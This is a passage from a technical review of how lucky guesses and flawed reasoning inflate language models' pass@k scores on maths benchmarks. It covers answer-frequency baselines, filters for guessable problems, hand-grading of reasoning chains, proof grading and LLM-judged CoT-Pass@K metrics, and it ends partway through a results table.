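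The scale exaggerates small differences when the list does well. One problem out of 128 is worth 0.8 points of coverage but 2.9 points of normalised coverage at k = 1,000. The scale is also lopsided, running from −2.7 for a model that solves nothing to a maximum of 1.

### What a score below the list means

A negative score doesn't prove that a model is guessing. A model could solve 40% of the problems every time and repeat a single wrong answer on each of the others. Its coverage would be 40% for any k, and at k = 1,000 its normalised coverage would be −1.2, although none of its successes would be lucky.

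The list also has two advantages over a model. It is based on which answers are common in this benchmark, and it contains no repeats. A thousand attempts by a model usually contain far fewer than a thousand different answers, as Yona and colleagues acknowledge. The earlier comparison of guessing with and without repeats showed that repetition alone can make a large difference. A model could therefore score well below the list whether it only guesses or never guesses.

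The coverage curves show only that guessing could explain the Pythia scores. Yona and colleagues concluded that Pythia's successes were mostly luck after they read ten of Pythia-12B's reasoning chains that ended in the right answer and found that the reasoning was wrong in nine.

A fairer comparison would limit the list to the number of different answers the model gave. If its 1,000 attempts at a problem contain 150 different answers, the list should contain the 150 most common training answers. Another option is to mark the model's 1,000 answers to one problem against the correct answer to another. Repeated answers and the model's tendency to produce certain numbers would then affect both scores equally. This would still underestimate how often a model could guess correctly by using the question, because the answers to a geometry problem are poor guesses for a probability problem.

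### Ten attempts and then the list

Yona and colleagues suspected that a model either knows an answer and gives it within a few attempts, or can do little better than guess. They tested this with a mixture of M attempts from the model and the k − M most common answers in the training data. They tried M = 1, 5 and 10, and the table shows M = 10.

| Model | Attempts (k) | Model alone | 10 model attempts, then the list |
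|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 100 | 83% | 83% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1,000 | 94% | 87% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 100 | 93% | 90% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 1,000 | 97% | 91% |

At k = 1,000, the mixture draws 1% as many samples from the model but reaches about 93% of the model's coverage. Yona and colleagues conclude that nearly all the benefit of repeated sampling comes from the first few samples.

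That comparison overstates how well the mixture does, because the list alone solves 73% of the problems. Llama-3-70B-Instruct gains 24 points over the list, and the mixture gains 18, three quarters as much. The mixture leaves 9% of the problems unsolved, compared with 3% for Llama's larger sample, a difference of about eight problems out of 128.

The mixture's success doesn't show that the model's later successes are guesses. Suppose the answer to a problem is 12, and the model solves it by valid reasoning once in 200 attempts. Ten attempts will probably miss it, but the list will include 12 because it is the ninth most common answer. Both the mixture and the full sample get credit, the mixture for a guess and the full sample for a rare valid solution. Problems with uncommon answers would be a cleaner test because the list wouldn't contain those answers.

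### Factual questions

The same experiment on factual questions had a different result. EntityQuestions is a set of short questions about people, places and works, such as which position a footballer plays. Yona and colleagues took 128 of them, covering 24 types, and drew 1,000 direct answers to each from two Gemini and two Gemma 2 models. The baseline guessed the most common training answers for the same type of question, so it was only partly blind. The models received similar help, since each prompt contained five solved examples of the same type.

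With many guesses, the list beat all four models, including Gemini-1.5-Pro. The mixture beat both the list and the model alone. When a model lacks a fact, its guesses tend to repeat a few plausible names, while the list keeps supplying new ones.

The list's performance depended mainly on the number of possible answers. It beat Gemini-Flash on questions about a player's position, which have only 52 different answers in the training data, but lost to it on questions asking for the name of someone's child, which have 9,608. Models have improved since 2024, but the advantage of trying every position once does not depend on the model.

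A list compiled in advance is of little use when answers rarely recur. Yona and colleagues give the example "Which land mammal has the longest tail?" The answer, the giraffe, is not common in the training data, but anyone could reach it by naming one land mammal after another. An experiment that measures this kind of guessing has to give the guesser the question.

### Answering without a reasoning chain

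Yue and colleagues checked whether luck could explain their results on AIME 2024. They had the base model, Qwen2.5-7B, answer each problem many times without a reasoning chain. If it was right at a low but non-zero rate, for example less than 5% of the time, they considered the problem guessable and removed it. They kept problems that the model often answered correctly, because they thought that these were probably easy and that the model could also solve them by valid reasoning. This left 18 of the 30 problems.

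They then compared the base model with its RL-trained version on the remaining 18 problems, this time allowing reasoning chains. The curves looked much as before, with the base model catching up as k grew. This is somewhat stronger evidence than it first appears, because the filter removes problems that the base model can guess but keeps those that only the RL-trained model can guess. Any advantage from luck on the remaining problems is therefore more likely to go to the RL-trained model. However, each of the 18 problems counts for 5.6 percentage points, so one or two of them can noticeably change the curves.

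Yue and colleagues call the filter heuristic, and it can go wrong in both directions. A low direct-answer rate may come from calculation rather than guessing. For example, a model may get a fairly easy problem right 3% of the time by doing some calculation without writing it down. If no wrong answer comes up more than 0.1% of the time, the right answer is too common by comparison to be an ordinary guess, but the filter still removes the problem.

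The filter also removes more problems when the model answers more times. A guesser that picks evenly from the 1,000 possible AIME answers gets at least one hit on about 10% of problems in 100 direct answers and on about 63% in 1,000. With enough answers, a rule that removes every problem with a low but non-zero rate would remove most of the AIME, even if the guess rate on each problem was 1/1000. The rule would be more stable if it removed only problems whose rate exceeded some minimum, such as 0.5%.

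The filter will keep some problems it should remove, such as those where the model always gives its default guess and that guess happens to be right. It will also keep problems whose answers the model has memorised, because recall produces a high direct-answer rate just as an easy problem does. A high rate of correct answers without written work is suspicious for an AIME problem, which takes strong students many minutes to solve.

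Problems that become guessable only after some reasoning are harder to detect. In the earlier example of an answer known to be a multiple of 12 below 200, a direct answer has perhaps one chance in a thousand of being right, but a guess made after working out those two facts has one chance in 17. Sampling direct answers would therefore rarely show that the problem is guessable, even though a model that reasons halfway and then guesses would soon hit the answer. This makes the direct-answer rate an imperfect estimate of β, the rate at which invalid reasoning ends in the right answer. The estimate can be too low when partial reasoning narrows the possible answers, and too high when the model has memorized the answer.

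If a model gets a problem right in 2 of 1,000 direct answers and in 30 of 1,000 attempts with a reasoning chain, writing out the steps clearly helps it reach the answer, but the steps may still be invalid.

### Screening questions before training

Guessing without reasoning can also help filter questions for RLVR, which rewards lucky guesses along with valid solutions. Before training, a model guesses each answer several times without reasoning, and the developer discards the question if any guess is right. With eight independent guesses and every answer equally likely to be guessed, this removes about 90% of four-option questions, 32% of questions whose answer is an integer from −10 to 10, and fewer than 1% of questions with 1,000 possible answers.

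This rule also discards questions the model nearly always answers correctly, which Yue and colleagues chose to keep. Discarding them makes sense in training, because a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a question it gets right every time. In a benchmark, discarding them would lower every model's score and hide the difference between easy and hard problems.

A discarded question may still be a good exercise. Many hard problems have 0, 1 or 2 as their answer, and a strict filter removes them while keeping easier problems with unusual answers. Developers who want to keep the hard problems can change them to ask for a second quantity as well.

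### Removing the answer choices

Benchmark designers can make guessing harder by dropping multiple-choice questions or removing their options. In *HARP* (2024), Yue, Madaan and colleagues (not the team behind the AIME filter) collected problems from American school contests, more than 4,000 of which came with options. For their main benchmark, they hid the options and asked for the answer itself. An annotator found 313 problems that need their options, and the team left these out.

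Hiding the options doesn't stop a model from recalling an answer it saw in training. On the hardest problems in the set, Llama 3.1 models often switched to the right answer without justification, and they scored slightly better there than on easier ones. The HARP team suspected that the models had seen these problems in training. These models are from 2024, but the same could happen to any model trained on public contest solutions.

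### MATH-Beyond

In *MATH-Beyond*, Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025) tested whether RLVR expands what a model can do, using problems that small models fail even with 1,024 attempts. They count it as an expansion if the RL-trained model solves a problem that the base model never solves.

They started with 53,682 problems from two public collections. They kept only problems with integer answers, and removed multiple-choice questions and those that needed a figure. They then discarded every problem that a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved within 16 attempts, and took a random sample of the rest. To catch faulty answer keys, they kept a problem only if o4-mini-high or GPT-5-Mini, two stronger OpenAI models, reached the listed answer within two attempts. Removing overlaps with standard benchmarks left 184 problems.

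They then drew 1,024 attempts at each problem from 21 open models with at most 8 billion parameters. The full benchmark consists of the 181 problems that at least one model failed on. Of these, 41 were failed by all 11 models they classed as base models, and 13 by all 21 models.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues describe no check for guessable answers. They removed multiple-choice questions because marking scripts often misread the answers, for example by rejecting "C" when the key has "C)1000". They required integers for a similar reason. The answers range from −3 to about a trillion, but the median is 408, so at least half fall within or below the AIME answer range.

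The selection provides some protection, though much more for the set of 41 than for the full benchmark. If every model had a guess rate of 1/1000 on a problem and no chance of a valid solution, a given model would miss it in all 1,024 attempts 36% of the time. If the models guess independently, all 11 base models would miss it only about once in 78,000 cases, so such a problem would almost never reach the set of 41. But the full benchmark requires only that at least one of 21 models miss it, which would happen nearly every time.

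The published sample from the set of 41 fits this pattern. Of its ten entries, one of which is a duplicate, eight have answers above 1,000, and the smallest answer is 436. Selecting problems that base models fail may therefore favour large answers as well as difficulty. A hard problem with the answer 6 would drop out as soon as one base model guessed it, while an easier problem with the answer 12,066 would stay. This may partly explain why the median difficulty for humans, as rated by GPT-5, is only 4 out of 10.

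#### Luck in the measured gains

For each RL-trained model, Mayilvahanan and colleagues report the share of its base model's unsolved problems that it solves within 1,024 attempts. They also include two Qwen3 models trained on a stronger model's reasoning chains.

| Model | Training | Unsolved by its base model | Newly solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | RL | 115 | 6 (5.2%) |
| Nemotron-1.5B, version 1 | RL | 115 | 9 (7.8%) |
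| Nemotron-1.5B, version 2 | RL | 115 | 11 (9.6%) |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | RL | 99 | 21 (21.2%) |
| Qwen3-4B | Stronger model's chains | 112 | 66 (58.9%) |
| Qwen3-8B | Stronger model's chains | 116 | 77 (66.4%) |

Even rare lucky guesses could explain the smallest gains. A guess rate of 1 in 10,000 would solve about 11 of 115 problems in 1,024 attempts each, as many as the best of the three 1.5-billion-parameter models solved. This doesn't prove that the gains came from luck, but the final answers alone can't rule it out. Explaining the Qwen3 gains the same way would require a guess rate of about 1 in 1,000 on every problem, which is much less plausible for problems that the base models had failed 1,024 times.

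Treating the base model's failure as permanent is also risky. A base model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, by luck or by valid reasoning, may well miss it in the selection run. If the same model then makes another 1,024 attempts, it has a 64% chance of solving the problem, and could appear to have gained a capability without any training. Mayilvahanan and colleagues recommend measuring the base model again before training it, which would show how large this effect is.

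The marking rules also make lucky passes slightly more likely. Mayilvahanan and colleagues think a response should pass if it boxes the right answer and later boxes a wrong one, and they list a script's rejection of such a response among common marking faults. Accepting these responses avoids some false rejects but lets one attempt contain several guesses.

Their counts also show how much the RL-trained models lost. On the full set of 181 problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter base model solved 66 and DeepScaleR-1.5B solved 39. Six of those 39 were new, so DeepScaleR failed on 33 problems that its base model had solved. Repeating the sampling would change some of these results, but it would not normally produce 33 losses and only six gains. The counts, like the drop at pass@256 that Yue and colleagues found, don't show whether the base model solved the lost problems validly or guessed the answers.

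### FrontierMath

FrontierMath's questions are written to prevent guessing. The benchmark, run by the research organisation Epoch AI, has 295 research-level problems in its main set and 43 in a harder tier. All but twelve are private, which reduces the risk of memorisation. Every answer is an integer or a symbolic expression. *First Proof* (2026) notes that this lets a program mark the answers and makes the problems suitable for reinforcement learning.

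The writers must make their problems "guessproof", and many answers are large or intricate. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) calls such measures only partial defences, since the marking still doesn't check whether the model reached the answer through correct reasoning.

Large numeric answers prevent blind guessing but do little to stop a model from relying on an unproved pattern. Suppose a problem asks how many ways one can build some structure of size 20, and the answer is 6,564,120,420. A model will not hit that number by chance, but it can count the cases for sizes 1 to 5, get 1, 2, 5, 14 and 42, recognise the Catalan numbers and look up the twentieth. Its answer is right, although it has not shown that the pattern continues.

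Newer benchmarks avoid the problem by not asking for short answers. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) uses open questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and states each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. A problem counts as solved only if the checker accepts the submission, so a correct guess about whether a conjecture is true gets no credit. Each problem in a related set of open problems has its own program, which tests whether a proposed mathematical object has the required properties. A lucky guess is harmless there because any object that passes is a solution. But nobody can solve the task if no such object exists.

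When a benchmark keeps the short answer, someone has to read the reasoning, because a list of guesses cannot show whether a model is only recalling what it has memorised. For Epoch AI's *Beyond benchmark scores*, fourteen mathematicians analysed 29 complete reasoning chains that o3-mini-high, an OpenAI model from early 2025, wrote on FrontierMath problems. They found that the model had very wide mathematical knowledge and was doing more than recalling memorised material.

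## Reading the sampled solutions by hand

Several teams have read models' reasoning chains by hand, and their results range from nearly every chain being valid to nearly every chain being nonsense.

With 10,000 attempts at each of 128 problems, Brown and colleagues had 1.28 million chains per model on GSM8K alone, too many to read by hand. Readers may therefore concentrate on problems that the model rarely gets right, for example on fewer than 5% of attempts. These problems drive pass@k at large k and are the most exposed to luck. For each one, the reader checks the steps of every attempt that reached the right answer and records whether at least one chain is valid. A success rate below 5% leaves at most six chains to read per problem with 128 attempts, and at most 51 with 1,024.

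### Counting problems or counting chains

Suppose 20 of 1,000 attempts at a problem end in the right answer, and one of those 20 chains of thought is valid. A reader who counts problems with at least one valid chain would count this as a success, even though only 5% of the chains that reached the right answer are valid.

The share of problems with a valid chain shows how much of a model's coverage would remain without lucky hits, so it is the figure that matters in the dispute over whether RLVR narrows what a model can solve. The share of correct answers with a valid chain matters to anyone who trains a model on its own correct answers, because it shows how far those answers can be trusted.

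The share of problems with at least one valid chain can be much higher than the share of correct answers with a valid chain. If each correct answer has an independent 10% chance of coming with a valid chain, then six correct answers include at least one valid chain 47% of the time, and 25 correct answers do 93% of the time. A model could therefore have a valid chain for nearly every problem even though nine in ten of its correct answers are lucky.

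Counting a problem as solved when the reader accepts at least one chain also magnifies the reader's own mistakes. A reader who wrongly accepts 5% of invalid chains has a 64% chance of accepting at least one of 20 invalid chains. Like the chance of a lucky guess, this chance rises with the number of samples.

### Chains from Llama and Pythia

Brown and colleagues read chains of thought to find out whether a verifier could pick out correct attempts. If a model writes nonsense and then guesses the right answer, recognising a good attempt may be as hard as solving the problem. They sorted their 128 GSM8K problems by how often Llama-3-8B-Instruct got them right, and read three chains that reached the accepted answer for each of 35 problems.

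| Success rate | Problems | Chains read | Valid | Invalid | Wrong answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 5 | 15 | 11 | 1 | 3 |
| 10–25% | 10 | 30 | 27 | 3 | 0 |
| 25–75% | 29 | 30 | 28 | 2 | 0 |
| 75–100% | 84 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 105 chains, 96 (91%) were valid. Three of the other nine came from the horse-racing problem, whose answer key Brown and colleagues found to be wrong while reading these chains. Without that problem, 96 of 102 chains (94%) were valid.

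The share of valid chains is probably even higher among all of the model's correct answers than in the sample. Brown and colleagues read chains from every problem in the two hardest groups but from only about one in eight of the easiest problems. The easiest problems produce most of the correct answers, and none of the chains read from them were invalid.

The hardest group matters most for pass@k at large k, but the evidence there is thin. Leaving out the faulty problem, 11 of 12 chains were valid. If the chains were independent, the 95% interval (the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the count) would run from 62% to nearly 100%. The real uncertainty is larger because the chains come from only four problems, and chains for the same problem may share a mistake. A problem with a 10% success rate has 1,000 correct answers in 10,000 attempts, and the team read three of them. They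 read only GSM8K solutions, so they did not check the 98.44% coverage they reported on MATH this way.

Yona and colleagues read MATH chains from a much weaker model, Pythia-12B, which was the best of the models that did worse than their list of common answers. Nine of the ten correct-answer chains they read were invalid. The 95% interval for the valid share runs from 0.3% to 45%, so even this small sample is good evidence that most of Pythia's correct answers were lucky.

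One of the nine concerns two cyclists, Josh and Mike, who live 13 miles apart and ride towards each other. Josh rides for twice as long as Mike at four fifths of Mike's speed, and the question is how far Mike has ridden when they meet. Josh covers 2 × 4/5 = 1.6 times Mike's distance, so 13 miles is 2.6 times Mike's distance, and Mike has ridden 5 miles. Pythia's solution instead gives Josh's distance as 2 × 5 = 10 miles, without explaining the 5. It then writes the equation 10 = 4x and concludes that x = 5, although the correct solution to that equation is 2.5. The number 5 is the fifth most common answer in the MATH training data, so guessing answers in order of frequency would have solved this problem on the fifth guess.

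### Problems with at least one valid chain

Yue and colleagues counted problems instead. For each model, they took the problems it solved at least once but in fewer than 5% of attempts, and read every chain that led to the right answer. On AIME 2024, they used only the 18 problems left after they filtered out those with guessable answers. They also read solutions by Qwen2.5-VL-7B (a version of Qwen2.5 that accepts images) and its RL-trained counterpart to a subset of hard mathematics problems with pictures. The intervals in the table treat the problems as independent draws from a larger pool of similar ones.

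| Benchmark | Model | Problems judged | With a valid chain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Before RL | 25 | 24 | 80% to nearly 100% |
| GSM8K | After RL | 25 | 23 | 74% to 99% |
| AIME 2024, filtered | Before RL | 6 | 5 | 36% to nearly 100% |
| AIME 2024, filtered | After RL | 6 | 4 | 22% to 96% |
| Visual mathematics | Before RL | 8 | 7 | 47% to nearly 100% |
| Visual mathematics | After RL | 8 | 7 | 47% to nearly 100% |

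The GSM8K result is fairly strong. Even at the bottom of the intervals, about three quarters of the rarely solved problems have a valid chain. The AIME counts are too small to support much. Both are consistent with a true rate of 50%, in which case half of the models' rare successes on such problems would lack a valid solution.

The base model solved seven of the filtered AIME problems on fewer than 5% of attempts. Yue and colleagues left one out because its solution skipped steps and they could not decide whether it was valid. The base model solved 5 of the 7 validly (interval 29% to 96%) if that solution is counted as invalid, and 6 of the 7 (interval 42% to nearly 100%) if it is counted as valid.

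The AIME figures don't show which model is luckier, because each model has its own set of rarely solved problems, and a problem leaves the set if training makes the model solve it often. But the readers failed to find a valid chain for only one or two of the base model's rarely solved AIME problems and two of the RL-trained model's. Removing these problems would lower both models' coverage by about the same amount, so this kind of luck doesn't seem to explain why the base model catches up on the 18 problems. The reading did not cover the 12 problems the filter removed, where luck is most likely, so it doesn't rule out luck in curves based on all 30.

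### What readers expect and what they overlook

In all three studies, the authors read the chains themselves, and each result agrees with the team's argument. Brown and colleagues hoped that verifiers would have valid chains to pick out, and found mostly valid ones. Yona and colleagues suspected guessing, and found mostly invalid chains. Yue and colleagues argued that base models can already reason their way to these answers, and found valid chains for most problems. The results may all be right, but a reader who knows which model wrote a chain may judge doubtful cases to fit what they expect. None of the three papers reports how often two readers agreed. Brown and colleagues did publish the chains they read, as did Yona and colleagues, so others can check their decisions.

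Readers also knew that the final answer was right, so they may have been tempted to fill a gap in the argument and credit the model with the missing step. Removing the final answers, mixing in chains that ended in wrong answers, and hiding the model names would reduce both problems.

Yue and colleagues print a solution with a small gap of this kind. The problem is to count the ways to fill a grid of two rows and three columns with digits so that the two three-digit numbers read across add up to 999 and the three two-digit numbers read down add up to 99. Qwen2.5-7B labels the top row a, b, c and the bottom row d, e, f, then writes without justification that a + d, b + e and c + f must all equal 9. This is true. The sum c + f must end in 9, and two digits add up to at most 18, so c + f = 9. Nothing carries over, so the same argument applies to b + e and then to a + d. The model then shows that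 a + b + c = 8 and correctly counts 45 solutions.

Most readers would accept this chain, and probably should. But the text doesn't show whether the model could have explained why nothing carries over or only assumed it. Whether a problem counts as solved can depend on how many such steps a reader allows, particularly when the evaluation needs only one acceptable chain.

### A list of errors

Wang, Yang and colleagues (not the team that estimated guess rates for MATH answers) gave their readers a written standard. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a "false positive" is a solution with the right answer and at least one of four faults:

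- a jump in reasoning, where the model leaves out essential steps
- a logical error, such as an unjustified assumption or a misapplied theorem
- a calculation error, even if another error may cancel it out
- a conceptual error, such as misreading the problem

Readers could ignore minor errors that did not affect the final answer.

The examples in the paper vary greatly in how much luck they needed. The worst example is Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's solution to a 2022 AIME problem, which asks for a remainder after division by 1,000. The solution outlines a plan to derive a formula, simplify it and calculate a ratio, but never includes the formula. It then gives 245, which is correct. A reader can't tell from this chain whether the model guessed the number or remembered it from training.

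In another example, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct has to find the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| when the polynomial ax² + bx + c stays between −1 and 1 for every x from 0 to 1. It assumes that the polynomial equals 1 at both ends and −1 in the middle, obtains 8x² − 8x + 1, and answers 17. It checks that this polynomial stays within the limits, which proves that 17 is possible, but it never shows that no larger value is. Still, someone who recognised the polynomial might have had good reason to make the same assumption.

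A third example involves very little luck. The model has to find the whole part of ∛4 + ∛2 + 1. It gives the sum as about 3.318 instead of about 3.847, but still correctly answers 3. Wang and colleagues present this as a calculation error, although it did not affect the final answer and a reader following their instructions could have ignored it.

Their false positive rate therefore measures how often a correct answer comes with a flawed solution. Many of those flawed solutions were far more likely to reach the right answer than a blind guess.

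### Automatic and manual accuracy

Wang and colleagues used this standard to see whether more attempts make correct answers more trustworthy. They compared automatic accuracy, the share of problems with a matching final answer, with manual accuracy, the share with a matching answer and no false positive. If f is the share of matching answers that are false positives, then

manual accuracy = automatic accuracy × (1 − f)

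In one experiment, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct made many attempts at each of 90 AIME problems from 2022 to 2024. A reward model chose one solution per problem, and people checked the reasoning in the chosen solutions whose answers were right. The share of problems with a right answer and the share with both a right answer and valid reasoning generally rose with more attempts. The gap between them did not close, so some right answers still came from flawed solutions. The same happened on 100 MATH problems with smaller models that searched for a solution step by step.

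The team also compared the reward model's choices with pass@k for Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct. Pass@k was far ahead under automatic marking, but its lead was much smaller under manual marking. Much of the extra coverage therefore came from problems where the model reached the right answer without a sound solution.

A later comparison by the same team shows that reading the solutions can change how models rank. The team compared two versions of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the standard Instruct version and Oat-Zero, which was trained with a variant of GRPO that rewards only the final answer. Each version attempted each of the 90 AIME problems 256 times, and a reward model again chose one solution per problem. The counts below are calculated from the percentages the team reported.

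| Model | Right answers | False positives | Sound solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oat-Zero | 27 (30.0%) | 7 | 20 (22.2%) |
| Instruct | 25 (27.8%) | 4 | 21 (23.3%) |

Oat-Zero leads by two problems on final answers but trails by one after the false positives found by reading are removed. The team attributes Oat-Zero's higher false positive rate to training that does not evaluate the steps. This is plausible, but chance could easily produce the difference between 7 false positives in 27 and 4 in 25. With samples of this size, reading is more useful for showing that a small lead is unreliable than for establishing which model reasons better.

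Another difficulty is that some models reason at length before writing a shorter solution for the user. The team examined 69 solutions with right answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a model of this type from early 2025. Many of the short solutions left out details that a reader would need to check them. Two contained an error that was not in the longer reasoning. A reader who saw only the short versions would have rejected both, although the model had reasoned correctly.

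### Two errors that cancel in Aimeville

Yue and colleagues' other printed solution, described earlier as a doubtful case, is harder to classify than any of Wang and colleagues' examples. In the town of Aimeville, all 900 residents own a bag of candy hearts, 195 own a diamond ring, 367 own golf clubs and 562 own a garden spade. Of these residents, 437 own exactly two of these things and 234 own exactly three. The task is to find how many own all four.

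Adding up the owners of each item gives 195 + 367 + 562 + 900 = 2024. This sum counts a resident with two items twice, one with three items three times and one with four items four times. To count everyone once, we subtract 1 for each resident with two items, 2 for each with three and 3 for each with four. If X residents own all four, then

900 = 2024 − 437 − 2 × 234 − 3X = 1119 − 3X

and X = 73.

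Qwen2.5-7B sets up this equation at once, but miscalculates the sum of the four numbers as 1717 instead of 2024. It gets a negative value for X, rejects it as impossible and starts again. On its second try, it uses an expression for all residents as if it counted only those who own exactly one item. X then cancels out, leaving 900 = 1924, which it also rejects as wrong.

On its third try, the model returns to the valid equation but makes the two errors of 100. It uses 1924 instead of 2024 for the sum of the owners, and 805 instead of 905 for 437 + 2 × 234, although it had correctly used 905 on both earlier tries. The model still gets 73 because 1924 − 805 and 2024 − 905 are both 1119.

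Either error alone would have given a wrong answer. With 1924 and 905, X would be 39⅔, and with 2024 and 805 it would be 106⅓. The model had just rejected a negative number of residents, so it might well have rejected a fractional number too and tried again. Retrying until the result looks plausible can correct real errors, but it also favours errors that happen to cancel.

The chain uses a valid method, but its arithmetic errors happen to produce the right answer. It is good evidence that the base model can find the right equation, which it wrote down twice, but weaker evidence that the model can solve the problem, because adding this way would usually give a wrong answer. One could test this by sampling many continuations from the valid equation. If most of them add correctly, the model can solve the problem and these errors were incidental, but if hardly any do, it got this answer by chance.

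The solution is probably a false positive by Wang and colleagues' standard, which includes solutions whose calculation errors cancel. But a careful reader applying the same instructions could argue that the errors are minor and together do not affect the answer.

This matters for the AIME count because Yue and colleagues picked the solution by hand, from 2,048 attempts, as an example of a correct chain. They evidently accepted such errors or overlooked them. They don't say whether Aimeville is one of the five AIME problems for which the base model had a valid chain. If it is, and it had no better chain, a strict reader would count valid chains for 4 of the 6 problems, the same as for the RL-trained model.

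### Why the results differ

Lucky guesses may have been about equally common for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-12B, even though their results look contradictory. Suppose that 0.4% of attempts without valid reasoning still end in the right answer. If a model finds a valid solution on 4.6% of attempts, 92% of its correct answers have valid reasoning behind them. If it finds one on only 0.045% of attempts, the share is 10%. These shares are close to those found in Llama's hardest group and in Pythia's ten chains. The two guess rates surely differed, since GSM8K and MATH have different kinds of answers, but a difference in ability is enough to explain most of the contrast.

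Valid chains on problems with a success rate of a few per cent don't show that a model's rarest successes also come from valid chains. Luck could explain a success rate of 5% only if the guess rate were about 5%, which is high for most numeric answers. But a guess rate of 0.01% is enough to explain one success in 10,000 attempts.

Wang and colleagues found that the false positive rate of Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct also rose with difficulty, from MATH to AIME and again to Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems. Larger models did not always have lower rates. On AIME, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a higher rate than Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, a far smaller model specialised in mathematics, because the Llama model skipped more steps and made more logical errors.

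The studies also counted different things. Brown and colleagues and Yona and colleagues sampled chains with right answers, Yue and colleagues looked for at least one valid chain per problem, and Wang and colleagues mostly read one solution per problem, selected by a reward model. Reward models give higher scores to solutions that look good, so the selected solutions may be sounder than random ones with correct answers. If Yona and colleagues had read every Pythia chain with a right answer and counted the problems with at least one valid chain, they might have reported a much higher figure.

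These models date from 2023 to early 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models, which find valid solutions to far more of these problems.

### Grading whole proofs

Grading the reasoning as well as the answer is one way to reduce doubts about lucky answers. The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), a harder contest than the AIME, requires complete proofs. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), by Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, tested 11 of the best reasoning models of the time on the 2025 contest and had experts grade their proofs. The team is part of MathArena, which evaluates models on recent mathematics competitions and found that the best models often beat 99% of human participants in contests marked by final answers. On the USAMO, the best model earned only about a quarter of the points.

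The low USAMO score shows that success on final answers was poor evidence of an ability to write proofs. The difference between those scores doesn't measure lucky hits, because USAMO problems are harder and graders expect a justification for every important step. The solution that found the polynomial 8x² − 8x + 1 would lose marks for not showing that 17 is the maximum, even if its author had good reason to believe it.

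Scoring solutions on a points scale also works better for cases such as Aimeville than marking them valid or invalid, because a grader can give credit for the right equation and deduct points for arithmetic errors.

Models have since improved greatly. LLM Stats' *USAMO 2026* page lists a score of 36 out of 42 for MiniMax M3, the only model it tracks on the 2026 contest. Two strong language models graded the proofs against rubrics written by human experts, and the lower of their two scores counted. The 2025 and 2026 results are not strictly comparable because the contests and graders differ, but the 2025 score clearly no longer reflects what models can prove.

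Human experts still grade some of the hardest tests. In the second round of First Proof, which Nature reported on in June 2026, mathematicians formally graded models' answers to research-level problems that were absent from the models' training data. Nature described it as the first test to combine these three features.

A bare number can't pass such a test, but a wrong proof sometimes can. A grader who overlooks the error in 2% of wrong proofs would accept at least one of 256 wrong proofs 99% of the time. Requiring two graders to agree would reduce this to about 10% if they overlook errors independently, which is unlikely when the gap in a proof is hard to spot. Expert grading therefore works best with a few attempts per problem. It is also slow, since even one attempt by each of 11 models at six problems produces 66 proofs.

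## Using another model to judge the reasoning

Reading every chain by hand quickly becomes impractical. Wen and colleagues drew 1,024 attempts at each of 60 AIME problems from two models, and about 30,500 of these reached the right answer. Reading those at ten minutes each would take one person about two and a half years of full-time work. The team instead had a language model judge the chains and checked some of its decisions by hand.

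### CoT-Pass@K

Their metric, CoT-Pass@K, credits an attempt only if its final answer is right and the judge accepts its reasoning chain. The estimator is the one for pass@k with a stricter count of successes. If d of the n attempts meet both conditions, the estimate for one problem is

1 − C(n − d, K) / C(n, K)

On one AIME 2024 problem, 43 of the base model's 1,024 attempts had the right answer, and a judge accepted the reasoning in four of them. Pass@100 is 99%, but CoT-Pass@100 is 34%.

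*Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (2025) uses a similar metric, which counts a problem as solved if at least one attempt with the right answer has an error-free reasoning chain. GPT-4o translates each chain into formal logic and classifies its errors.

### The judge and the checks on it

Wen and colleagues chose DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a small open model distilled from the much larger DeepSeek-R1-0528, as their judge. Its prompt contains the problem and the solution but not the answer key. The judge must check the solution for calculation, logical and conceptual errors and for missing steps, then answer yes or no.

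The judge sometimes gave different verdicts on the same chain, so the team asked for three verdicts for each chain and combined them in three ways. A chain passes the any-correct rule with one approval, the majority-correct rule with two, and the all-correct rule with three.

The manual checks covered problems where a model occasionally reached the right answer but the judge rejected every chain. One example is to find the greatest number less than BD² for every rhombus ABCD that has its vertices on a given hyperbola and its diagonals crossing at the origin. Qwen2.5-32B wrongly assumes that the rhombus is a square with diagonal a. It then places a point of the hyperbola at (a/2, a/2), as if that point were a/2 from the origin, and gets a² = 480. This answer is right only because of the second mistake, since a correct calculation for a square gives 960. The judge flagged both steps.

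Checking rejected chains can reveal false rejects but not false accepts. Wen and colleagues published examples of the judge's decisions but no error rate. In an earlier version of the paper, they also reported that for every difficult case, at least one of the three rules classified the chain correctly. But this is guaranteed whenever the verdicts disagree, because any-correct accepts the chain and all-correct rejects it.

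### Results on five benchmarks

The experiment compared the base model, Qwen2.5-32B, with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version of it that another team had trained with a GRPO-style method on about 17,000 problems with integer answers. The base model caught up on pass@k as K grew, but the RL-trained model stayed well ahead on CoT-Pass@K for AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every K up to 1,024.

Wen and colleagues repeated the judging with two stronger open models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. Both were slightly stricter but gave the same overall result. The table uses the team's per-problem counts from gpt-oss-120b under the majority-correct rule.

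| Benchmark | Model | pass@1 | CoT-Pass@1 | pass@1,024 | CoT-Pass@1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Base | 8.7% | 5.6% | 86.7% | 50.0% |
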